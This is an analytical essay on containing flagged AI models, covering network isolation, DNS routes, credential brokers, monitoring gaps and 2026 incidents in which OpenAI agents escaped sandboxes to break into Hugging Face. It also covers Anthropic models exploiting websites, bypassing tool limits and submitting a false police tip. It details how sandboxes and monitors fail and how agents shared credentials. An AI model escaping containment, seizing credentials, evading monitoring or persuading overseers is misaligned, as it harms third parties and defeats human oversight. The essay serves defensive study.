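With **no connection**, the model works only with what the developer put in the sandbox beforehand. The developer has to trust whoever configured the network. A configuration mistake let Claude models break into real organizations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic searched its records and found four such incidents, all in evaluations that the same outside partner built. Anthropic ran the evaluations it reported in July on machines with no access to its own sensitive systems, which protected Anthropic but not the organizations its models attacked.

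Before each run, a developer can try to reach outside addresses from inside the sandbox and refuse to start the run if any address responds. This test won't detect open routes that the developer didn't think to try.

The developer can let the model search and browse a **stored copy of the web**. The model's requests go to the developer's own server and never reach the real sites. The developer has to trust that server and know what is in the collection, since a saved page might include a working password or messages that other agents left on a public site. The saved pages should be read-only, or copies of the model could use them to leave each other messages. If a page is missing, the server should return an error rather than fetch the live version.

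**An allowlist** lets the sandbox make live connections only to approved destinations. Every service on the list becomes part of the sandbox's boundary. Suppose the list contains only a package store. The firewall checks that traffic is going to the store, but it can't control what the store does next. If a flaw in the store's software lets a visitor run commands, the model can reach whatever the store's machine can reach. The developer therefore has to trust the store's code, settings and administrators. Even without such a flaw, a listed service that forwards messages or publishes uploads for its users will do the same for the model.

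The risk grows with the number of services on the list. If each service independently had a 5% chance of containing a flaw that the model could find and use, the chance of at least one such flaw would be about 40% for ten services (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and about 64% for twenty.

For a capable model, 5% may be far too low. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reduced the connections from its research environment but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. It then assigned agents to look for weaknesses. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents "found vulnerabilities in almost every one of these services". The flaws gave the agents only limited forms of internet access, and the search used a vast amount of computing. Even so, OpenAI had chosen to keep these services after a serious incident, when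 it had every reason to choose carefully.

With a **filtered live connection**, the model can reach much of the web, but software inspects each request before letting it through. *OpenAI Deploys Web Index Defense Against AI Agent Data Theft* (Lang, 2026) describes one such filter. An agent might add a user's private details to the end of a link, where the site's owner could read them. OpenAI's software therefore compares each requested address with an index of the web that has no access to users' conversations. An address already in the index presumably doesn't contain anything from the conversation.

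Filtering network access protects users when an attacker tricks a cooperative model into leaking their data, but a flagged model can still do harm at a well-known address, as OpenAI's agent did at the Medicare statistics portal. The developer has to trust the filter to recognize harmful requests and trust the security of every site the model can reach. Fixing configuration mistakes wouldn't remove this risk. In one test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and Anthropic reports that the model took unauthorized actions online.

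A flagged model should usually have either no network connection or a stored copy of outside content instead of live access. An allowlist is defensible when it contains only one or two services that the developer runs and could shut down without much disruption. A filtered live connection is the hardest option to justify, because its safety depends on judging what the model is trying to do.

### Name lookup and shared services

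A sandbox's owner may overlook DNS, the internet's naming system, as a connection to the outside. Before a program can contact a website by name, it has to get the site's numeric address from a server called a resolver. If the resolver doesn't have the address, it forwards the query, which can eventually reach a server that the name's owner controls. A firewall can block every web page and still allow these lookups, since most networked software depends on them. The program chooses the text of the query and the answer comes from outside, so information can travel both ways. The resolver for a flagged model's sandbox should contain only the internal names that the job needs and should never forward a query.

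Reviewers should be equally suspicious of shared internal services. OpenAI's package server was an internal machine, so a sandbox that could reach only that server might have looked offline on a network diagram. For each machine the sandbox can send anything to, reviewers should check whether that machine can reach the internet and whether another sandbox can read what the model sends. If either is true, they should count the machine as a connection.

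Some of these connections are avoidable. The host machine can measure a sandbox's computing use from outside and record the requests that cross the boundary. Software outside the sandbox can also handle authentication. These changes take engineering work and may lose some detail about what happens inside, but they leave the model with fewer services to attack.

### OpenAI's incident of September 20

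By September 2026, OpenAI had replaced live internet access for its frontier models during training with what it calls an offline world, built from saved web pages. On September 20, a research model in training used a DNS misconfiguration to get out of the offline world and contact an outside chatbot, according to a company statement that ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces. OpenAI had meant to filter DNS lookups, but they still provided a route out of the sandbox.

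Detection worked well. The Insider reports that a monitor, a second model that watches the one in training, caught the incident. OpenAI's timeline shows an alert within 15 minutes and a human review three minutes later, but the run stopped only after about two and a half hours. If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm applied here, the run should have stopped within the first hour.

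OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days while agents searched the research environment for other weaknesses. Training resumed on October 1. OpenAI has since made stopping a run faster. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. An automatic stop will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but that is a minor problem compared with leaving a model online while people discuss what to do.

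On October 23, OpenAI described the new arrangements in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Its agents keep their browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer, but use them on a large indexed collection of saved web content. They can communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI requires the boundary to hold even against "sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it", as quoted in IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), which misdates the incident to September 2. This standard is right for a flagged model and much stricter than preventing accidental access.

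OpenAI now restricts the model's privileges in its sandbox, puts the workload in a virtual machine, and cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. The last measure matters most for an incident like September's, because a mistake in one sandbox's settings should no longer open a route to the internet by itself. But TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now, because some monitoring and testing require outside connections. Each of those connections needs the same scrutiny as an entry on an allowlist.

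### Anthropic's October review

Anthropic's models misbehaved on websites they had permission to visit. On October 9, the company published a review that went beyond its cybersecurity tests and covered four categories of cases. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic described most of the behavior as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task as given.

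In the first, models exploited flaws in websites. Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the university's server, and used the flaw to run commands there and complete its calculations.

Models also submitted forms they shouldn't have. An unreleased research model was working with a practice copy of a government form. After the copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it, the model submitted the real form. In another evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

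The third category was getting public data without paying the required fee. Mythos 5 did this twice, using access tokens that the websites send to visitors' browsers. Finally, several models used free outside services to get around limits that Anthropic had placed on its web-fetching tools. Those limits were meant to block unwanted actions, so avoiding them weakened a safeguard even when the model only read a page.

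Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a web form while it was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It wrote as someone who remembered seeing a person matching the suspect's description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not cover submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and did not intend to deceive anyone. The Philadelphia police flagged the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

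The model sent the tip on July 18, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on September 28. The police department called the delay "unacceptable". OpenAI's monitor took 15 minutes in September, and the network rules probably explain much of the difference. When a sandbox is supposed to be offline, any outside traffic is a violation, so software can detect it without analyzing its content. Anthropic's models were allowed on the web, so a monitor would have had to identify one improper form among many permitted requests.

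The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic cut all its internal evaluations off from the live internet, discontinued some public evaluations and moved others offline. Anthropic also updated its web tools to detect and block unsafe behavior, and the new version blocked every reported case. The tools needed to pass that test, but it was an easy one because Anthropic already knew about those cases. The result gives little idea of how often the tools would miss new unsafe behavior.

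Anthropic is also removing or fixing training environments that reward models for getting around tool restrictions. This could make the models less inclined to try, which cutting network access can't do.

The company judged the real-world effects minimal and said that, to its knowledge, no case involved customer data or its internal systems. The cutoff would have prevented most of the cases, but not all. The new rule covers only evaluations, and in one of the two cases of unpaid data, a company researcher was using Mythos 5 for internal work.

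The restrictions at both companies apply to training and evaluation, and customers' models can still use the internet. OpenAI argues that research is different because models in development may not have finished their safety training. OpenAI explained in November that the models its employees use can also get broader access to the internet, as well as to Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. For those models, the company relies more on alignment and live monitoring. Taking a flagged model's evaluations offline may therefore not restrict the copies that the developer's staff use.

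### The dispute over the cost

One objection to going offline is that complex web research is hard to reproduce. A saved collection of pages won't include this morning's news or anything that nobody thought to save. Some websites also respond differently to each visitor, so a copy has to simulate the site's behavior as well as store its text. A model that performs well on the copy may do worse on the real web, and the developer might learn this only after release.

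OpenAI replies that training and most testing don't need the live internet. That is plausible for teaching a model to search and use a browser, since those skills don't depend on current pages. Anthropic's decision to discontinue some evaluations suggests that saved pages can't replace live access for every task. A flagged model should stop doing the tasks that need live access, at least for a while. If it needs a current page, a person or a separate program can fetch the page and add it to the saved ones. This is slow, and the model's requests still carry information out, so someone should read them before they go out.

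The other objection concerns air-gapping, which means physically separating the computers from all outside networks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that separating AI data centers from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the security benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer has pointed to the complexity of training, which draws on many resources and tools and uses environments that thousands of researchers build and change. Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that the engineer still considers sandboxing a tractable problem.

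In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026), security experts argued that the models with the strongest hacking abilities may need fully isolated test environments rather than ordinary network controls, because OpenAI's agents had already bypassed such controls.

The two sides are partly discussing different things. Adler's estimate of the burden applies to whole data centers. OpenAI took its models offline without relocating its researchers, using network controls that let staff work remotely. This is much less burdensome than an air gap, but a model could still get out through the staff connections and supporting services. Anthropic had also started restricting access about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, so a company that goes offline in this weaker sense is no longer the only one doing so.

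Keeping live access also means using computing power for monitoring. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the model activity it covered, though the figure varied widely between workloads. An offline model needs monitoring too, but monitoring is simpler when all outside traffic is forbidden.

Physical separation may be practical for a single flagged model. A developer that only wants to study the model could run one copy on a few disconnected servers, with a small team in the same building. The developer couldn't continue large-scale training or use the model for thousands of jobs on this setup, but it may not want to do either until it understands the misbehavior.

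### Keeping credentials out of reach

Models sometimes look for credentials without being told to. Anthropic observed "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" when its staff tried out Claude Opus 4.6, according to NDTV. A developer should assume a flagged model will use any credential it can find.

The best protection is to keep credentials outside the sandbox. Suppose an agent needs one customer's record from a database. It sends a request without a password to a broker, a small program outside the sandbox. The broker checks that the current job is allowed to read that record, adds the password and contacts the database. It returns the record with any login details removed. The agent never sees the password, so it can't store it or pass it to another copy of itself.

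The agent can still use the access the password gives through the broker, which could become a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. The broker must therefore check each request against what the job needs. A broker that forwards any request to the database is almost as dangerous as giving the agent the password, although the developer can shut it off in one place.

Each credential should also work for only one run and one system, and should be read-only unless the job needs to write. When many jobs share a credential, canceling it disrupts all of them, so staff may hesitate to do it. Separate credentials also let investigators see which run made a request.

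A short-lived credential limits the damage from theft. If a token expires after 15 minutes, a copy left in a file is useless the next day. But expiry doesn't help if the model can also reach the system that issues new tokens, as OpenAI's agents could after earlier agents had stolen a signing key. That system therefore needs stronger protection than any individual token.

A secure vault protects credentials only if it releases them to the right programs. Metaverse Post's *OpenAI Unveils Research Infrastructure Architecture For Secure Training Of Advanced AI Models* (2024) describes a system that gave secrets only to authorized workloads and users, and required several people to approve access to sensitive resources. These are sensible protections against an intruder, but a flagged model may be running inside an authorized workload, so the developer also has to withdraw that workload's authorization.

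Open browser sessions are easy to overlook. Once a user has logged in to a website, the browser holds a token that keeps the session open, so an agent operating that browser can act as the user without knowing the password. In 2025, testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation combined two flaws in ChatGPT Agent with planted instructions. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that the attack, which worked about half the time, could have let an attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. A flagged model that operates a logged-in browser can already act as the user on those websites without an outside attacker, so it should get a fresh browser with no open sessions.

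### Restricting outside services

Outside services include email, payment systems, rented computers and company databases that someone else hosts. A developer can often let a model read from a service without letting it write. The service itself should enforce this by issuing a read-only credential. If the service doesn't offer read-only access, staff can copy the necessary data into the sandbox.

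An action's name may not show whether it only reads data or also changes it. Searching a database usually only reads data, but a search form might also save the query where other people can see it. Opening a link in an email may confirm a subscription. A reviewer should find out what the service records or changes after each type of request, and treat the request as a write if nobody knows.

When a task involves writing to an outside service, the model can prepare a draft that the software holds until a person approves it. The software has to hold the draft because the model may not stop in time, even when instructed to. Haiku had an instruction to stop before the last step, but it misidentified that step and repeatedly submitted forms. If its browser had been unable to submit forms, the mistake would not have affected the real site.

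The person approving a message, form or payment should see its exact contents and recipient, not a summary from the flagged model, and the software should send that version unchanged. If a job requires sending hundreds of messages a day, nobody will check them all carefully, so it is a poor fit for this model.

Spending limits belong with the bank or payment provider, where the agent can't change them. The limit has to cover all copies of the model together, because a thousand runs with $20 each could spend $20,000. Even a small payment can buy something with lasting effects, such as a phone number for opening new accounts or a rented server that keeps running after the developer stops the agent. A flagged model should normally have no money to spend, and a person can make any purchase the job requires.

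Cutting off the model's access to a service doesn't cancel what the model has already set up there. An email may be scheduled for the next morning, or a forwarding rule may still be sending incoming messages to another address. Someone has to log in to each service the model used, look for scheduled actions, new accounts and active rentals, and cancel them by hand.

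## What sandbox escapes show about the method

All the restrictions described so far work only if the model can't escape the sandbox. OpenAI's sandbox failed in July 2026, although OpenAI had tested and validated it. The resulting break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented test of how much protection a sandbox gives against a capable model.

### How the containment failed

OpenAI's sandbox gave each agent a computer with a shell, a browser and a way to install software. Separate controls determined what the computer could contact. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company wanted to prevent unauthorized outbound traffic and visits to prohibited destinations, and to be able to trace each network action to the model that took it. The rules varied by job because some required a browser or software packages and others required neither.

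The agents that escaped were working on ExploitGym with reduced safeguards and little besides the sandbox to block their access to the internet. OpenAI wanted to measure the most they could do, so it left out the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, the instructions that limit what models in its products do, and the second model that reviews risky actions. It also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations.

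On July 9, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One then tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent got out through the package server, which had its own connection for downloading software and contained unknown flaws. The network controls worked as designed, but they allowed access to a service that could go online on the agent's behalf.

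Over the next few days, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of computers that work together). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds up Hugging Face's daily totals to 17,613 actions. The agents also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and stored stolen material in someone's account at another service. Inside OpenAI, they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

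### Missed warnings and late detection

An agent first used the package server to reach the internet on May 26, more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI staff noticed parts of what was happening in late May, on June 27 and on July 5, but each time the work continued or soon resumed. OpenAI says this kind of behavior doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, which may explain why nobody connected these observations.

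Hugging Face found the intrusion first, cut off the agents' access on July 13, and disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19 and concerned different activity inside OpenAI. OpenAI connected this activity to the attack on Hugging Face only on July 20, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

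OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors by studying this incident, so the result mainly shows that they would detect the same behavior again. Outside scrutiny of the missed warnings has also been limited. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, so the account of May and June comes largely from OpenAI itself.

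### What OpenAI repaired and what its red team found

OpenAI removed the package server and put two separately enforced network barriers around high-risk jobs, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster. It also added controls to prevent a compromised job from changing its own network rules, and began installing tripwires, which are decoys that raise an alarm when something accesses them.

After another model escaped on September 20, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the research environment. According to the company's summary, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and configuration mistakes in services OpenAI ran. These weaknesses let them escape sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate with agents they should have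 been isolated from.

Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the agents escaped from virtual machines too, and found a way to exchange messages through shared hardware. OpenAI says it has disclosed and fixed the flaws in the virtual machines. It also added monitoring checks for agents that try to collaborate.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs include. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem. They didn't release a new version until OpenAI told them about the flaw. For months, a developer who installed every available update would still have had the vulnerable code.

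According to OpenAI's statement in The Tribune, the campaign found no easy way onto the internet that agents could also have hidden from the company's monitoring. That does not rule out a route that is easy to use but visible to monitoring, or a hidden one that takes a lot of work to find. The result also depends on how well the testing agents searched. A stronger model might find something they missed, and a flagged model used as a tester might not report everything it found.

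### What METR and Redwood found in the monitoring

If a sandbox fails, the developer depends on monitoring to notice. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI between July 21 and August 11 to examine its monitoring of agents used inside the company. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found a potential way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around their restrictions and act with all the permissions of the person running them.

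Some agent activity was outside OpenAI's monitoring system. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that researchers estimated only 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from the company's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. They also found two settings that could turn off monitoring for new agents.

These findings concern what agents could have done rather than observed behavior. They describe the system on or before July 21, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the visit. OpenAI says it has since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the repairs. Outsiders can't easily judge the repairs either, because OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact.

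### How often models escape

Published rates vary widely because the tests differ. When Marchand and colleagues put leading models in containers with common configuration mistakes, the models escaped reliably. The UK AI Security Institute's agents took unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, but this isn't an escape rate because those agents had live internet access. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 evaluation runs, or about one in 23,500, and in those six the connection was open by mistake. None of these figures measures how likely a capable model is to escape a well-built sandbox.

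A model's escape rate also depends on its task and how long it works, so a sandbox that contains the model for an hour of routine work may not contain it for days of work on an impossible problem. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym (22%), and those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on their message board. Agents were also more likely to find and use the board when OpenAI let them do more reasoning.

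The developer can measure the escape rate in its own sandbox, but testing alone can't easily show that the rate is very low. If 3,000 independent runs produce no escapes, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million runs without an escape. These estimates are also valid only if the model behaves the same way in the tests as it does later, which is a risky assumption about a model that has deceived its overseers.

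### The arithmetic of layers

Since nobody can test for such low rates directly, a developer may try to reach them by putting one barrier inside another. How much this helps depends on whether the barriers fail for separate reasons.

Take an invented example with two layers, a sandbox and a network barrier around it, each of which fails once in 1,000 runs. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same run is:

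1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that 5% of each layer's failures have a cause that defeats the other layer as well. The chance of a joint failure from that cause is:

0.05 × 1/1,000 = 1/20,000

This escape rate is 50 times as high as when the failures are independent. Over 100,000 runs, the developer should expect about 5 escapes instead of 0.1.

The table extends the example. All the numbers are illustrative.

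| Arrangement | Chance of escape per run | Runs | Expected escapes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, independent failures | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Two layers, 5% of failures shared | About 1 in 20,000 | 100,000 | 5 | 99% |
| Three layers, 5% of failures shared by all | About 1 in 20,000 | 100,000 | 5 | 99% |
| Two layers, 1% of failures shared | About 1 in 90,000 | 100,000 | 1.1 | 67% |
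| Two layers, 5% of failures shared | About 1 in 20,000 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 5% |

A third layer adds little protection if the cause that defeats the first two also defeats it. The developer reduces the risk more by finding and removing shared causes of failure, or by running the model less. Cutting 100,000 runs to 1,000 reduces the expected escapes a hundredfold without any new software. Such a cut would be hard to accept for a commercial product but may be acceptable for a flagged model.

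Shared causes of failure are easy to find in the events of 2026. The 956 secrets that OpenAI's agents could read included credentials for sensors in its security monitoring tool, according to Axios. An agent that escapes with such credentials may be able to interfere with the system meant to detect it, so a containment failure could also cause a detection failure. Programs on both sides of a boundary could also use the same compression tool, such as Brotli. And if one administrator configures both the sandbox and the firewall, the same misunderstanding can affect both. OpenAI's technical report therefore calls for overlapping controls that are independent of one another.

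The example also treats each run as a separate attempt, which is too optimistic if agents can share what they learn. In July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the message board for others to use, so later runs no longer had to find their own way to get access. If one run in 20,000 leads to an escape, the first escape would come after about 20,000 runs on average, but many more could follow quickly if agents can read each other's notes.

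Incomplete monitoring leaves some escapes unseen. METR and Redwood estimated that monitoring covered between 75% and 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents. If a monitor with that coverage caught every escape in the traffic it covered, and the five escapes in the example were spread evenly across all traffic, it would miss between 0.3 and 1.25 of them on average. It could miss more if the model knew which traffic was unmonitored and chose to act there.

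### Whether sandboxing is enough

People who have studied these incidents disagree about whether better engineering would have prevented them. In July, the technology news site The Stack argued that the escape resulted from poor construction rather than the sandbox design, and that the agents had left through the package service OpenAI had let them use. On July 1, about a week before the escape, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj had given a public talk on isolating agents in small virtual machines and warned that a model might try to take control of its machine because it was trying too hard to be helpful.

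Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that this access was "entirely unnecessary." People or other agents could have fetched the packages and put them somewhere the sandboxed agents could only read. He also suggested a data diode, a hardware device that lets data travel in only one direction. OpenAI later removed the package server from its research sandboxes, which suggests he was right about the access.

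But The Stack wrote this before OpenAI disclosed in its technical report that agents had also taken control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. On July 20, OpenAI ordered every research workload to use a virtual-machine sandbox, which suggests that some hadn't been doing so. The strong isolation described in Bhardwaj's talk may therefore not have been in place everywhere. That would support the complaint about construction, but not the claim that the sandboxes were sound.

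In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) criticizes OpenAI for ignoring what its staff saw in May and for rebuilding the package server in July without patching an operating-system flaw that had been public for weeks. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents used a publicly known operating-system flaw in taking over its research cluster on July 19, so prompt patching might have prevented that. It would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which began with previously unknown flaws in the package server. Pausing the runs in May until staff understood the problem would probably have prevented both.

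Green also points to similar incidents at Anthropic and Google, and to the September escape, which came after OpenAI had spent two months on repairs. Containment is probably harder than the critics of July's sandbox suggest if several well-funded companies keep failing at it. But failures can also result from mistakes in the setup, rather than from models defeating good defenses. In another case that OpenAI disclosed, its models broke into a real website during a test that Irregular ran. The test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, so the models didn't need a sophisticated escape to get online, and the fictional target had the same name as a real site.

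A more pessimistic view is that containment can't keep pace as models get better at finding flaws. The red-team campaign is better evidence for this than the July incident. OpenAI's agents found weaknesses in almost every service the company had kept after July, and in virtual machines that security engineers generally trust. A sandbox consists largely of software that other people wrote, and its owner may have to wait for them to fix it. The owner also has to close every route, because one is enough for the model to escape.

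The developer has some advantages over the model. It can use its own models to search for flaws before the flagged model can, and its testers can work with source code and settings that the flagged model may never see. It can also remove a service instead of trying to fix every flaw in it. But it would have to repeat the search for flaws as models improve and the environment changes, and smaller developers may be unable to afford the computing for this.

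Even an imperfect sandbox can limit harm and give people time to respond. In July, more than three days passed between the agents' return to the internet and their first theft of secrets from a Hugging Face server. Getting past the barriers also made the agents easier to notice. They set off an alert by scanning the network in June, crashed the package server in July, and set off another alert two weeks later with unusual requests for access. An agent with an open connection would not have needed to do any of this. The extra time helped little, though, because nobody stopped the agents while they were still inside. But in September, a monitor caught the escape within minutes, and OpenAI then stopped the run.

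A quieter model might give fewer warnings, and the flaw that METR and Redwood found could have hidden some of them. So this view depends on monitoring that the model can't reach and on staff who are willing to stop a run. OpenAI has come close to adopting this view. In November, it wrote that the July incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. But the company still depends heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how its models will behave.

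In the July incident, the agents escaped through a connection that OpenAI could have done without, so the incident doesn't show that containment is hopeless. But the red-team results make it hard to believe that careful construction would be enough to contain the strongest models. Sandboxing is still justified as a way to limit harm and gain time, provided that the developer removes every connection it can and acts on the first credible alert.

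### A bad disposition with weak or strong hacking ability

Most of this argument concerns models that are very good at finding flaws in software. A developer may flag a model for sabotage or deception even though it lacks this skill. A sandbox gives much better protection against such a model, because the model is unlikely to find an undiscovered flaw in the virtual machine.

A model that is weak at finding flaws could still escape through an open connection or with a password left in a file. It could also use what stronger models have found. In July, the internal research model led the attack, but an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the break-ins at Hugging Face and ran its own commands on a server there. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access with a key and code that earlier agents left behind. A flagged model should therefore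 never share storage with stronger models or inherit a workspace from one.

With those routes closed, the main danger from a weak model comes from the work it is allowed to do. The agent in the simulated laboratory ruined the training job without exploiting a security flaw. The developer should focus on limiting what such a model can change and on checking the model's work, since a stronger virtual machine would help little.

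A model with a bad disposition and strong hacking ability needs much stricter treatment. The developer should assume the model can find a flaw in any service it can reach, even one that has passed earlier tests. It should remove shared services, keep the monitoring system's credentials somewhere the sandbox can't reach, and allow only a few short runs. If the work requires thousands of long runs or a live connection, a different model should do it.

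The developer also has to find out which kind of model it has, and size is a poor guide. The research model that led the July attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. A hacking test gives better evidence, but a deceptive model could fail one on purpose. The developer should plan for a model that is strong at both unless it has good evidence of weakness that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

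## Risks that remain after removal, and risks that removal creates

Even if the developer plans for the most dangerous kind of model and the sandbox holds, some risk remains. A flagged model that has no shell, network connection or credentials, and can only answer questions from staff, can still do harm if someone believes a wrong answer and acts on it. Removing tools can also make some misbehavior more likely, and it has enough drawbacks that people will want to loosen the restrictions.

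### What a model can do with text alone

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. Even if the customer blocks all unauthorized access, the program may do its job badly or leak the data to its owner. Lampson called preventing leaks the confinement problem and proposed rules for solving it. He saw no general technical solution to bad work short of certifying the program, but he pointed out that the customer at least has the incorrect output as evidence, while a leak usually leaves no sign.

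That evidence is less useful with a flagged model, because somebody has to recognize that the output is wrong. Anyone can check a column of figures by adding it up, but an expert may need days to check advice about how to train another model. Suppose the lead in the simulated laboratory takes away the agent's file access and only asks it why a training run keeps failing. The agent could recommend a setting that quietly weakens the training, and she might apply it herself. The log would then show an authorized person making an ordinary change.

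A restricted model can also misreport its work, and it may have more opportunities to do so. If it can't run a test, its claim that the code passes is at best a guess, so the developer should rely on the test software's output instead.

The model can also try to persuade a reader to do something it can't do itself, such as run a command or restore a permission. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares how well current models and skilled humans persuade people. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared each change in rating with that of people who had chatted with an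 AI about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
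| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching, in which they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They improved by an average of 1.0 point, too little to distinguish from chance.

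In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21p over the comparison group, while talking to canvassers with experience fundraising for the charity raised it by about 7p. When the researchers followed up with participants in September 2026, the AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on a new donation.

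The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far people's opinions moved, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were also barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of its claims were false (correlation 0.05). Staff who ask a flagged model about an unfamiliar subject could be in much the same position, so these findings matter more for a restricted model than the contest with debaters does.

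But the researchers told the models to persuade, so the experiments measured how well the models could do it, not whether they would manipulate people without being told to. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the model sometimes manipulated or deceived other participants when pushed to pursue a narrow goal, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

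Unlike a flagged model's overseers, the participants also didn't know whether they were talking to an AI, had no reason to distrust it, and risked very little by changing their minds. An engineer who knows that the model has sabotaged work should be harder to persuade, especially to break a rule she could be fired for breaking. But she may talk to it every day for months, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would strengthen the effect. The results are a reason to worry about persuasion, but they don't show how often a restricted model would persuade its overseers.

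A developer can take the simple precaution of limiting the length and speed of a flagged model's replies. In the study, the AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A model under similar limits might still be as persuasive as a champion debater.

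### The reader as part of the boundary

The idea of keeping a dangerous AI safe by letting it only answer questions is older than today's models. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analyzed an "Oracle AI", a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. They considered a hypothetical Oracle AI far more intelligent than people and found that it would be difficult to control even with this restriction.

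By their argument, the human reader is part of the boundary. An answer that nobody reads is harmless but useless. To benefit from it, someone has to read it and act on it, and that person has the access the model lacks. The model therefore doesn't need to get past the physical barrier if it can influence the person. Improving the virtual machine doesn't make that person any harder to mislead.

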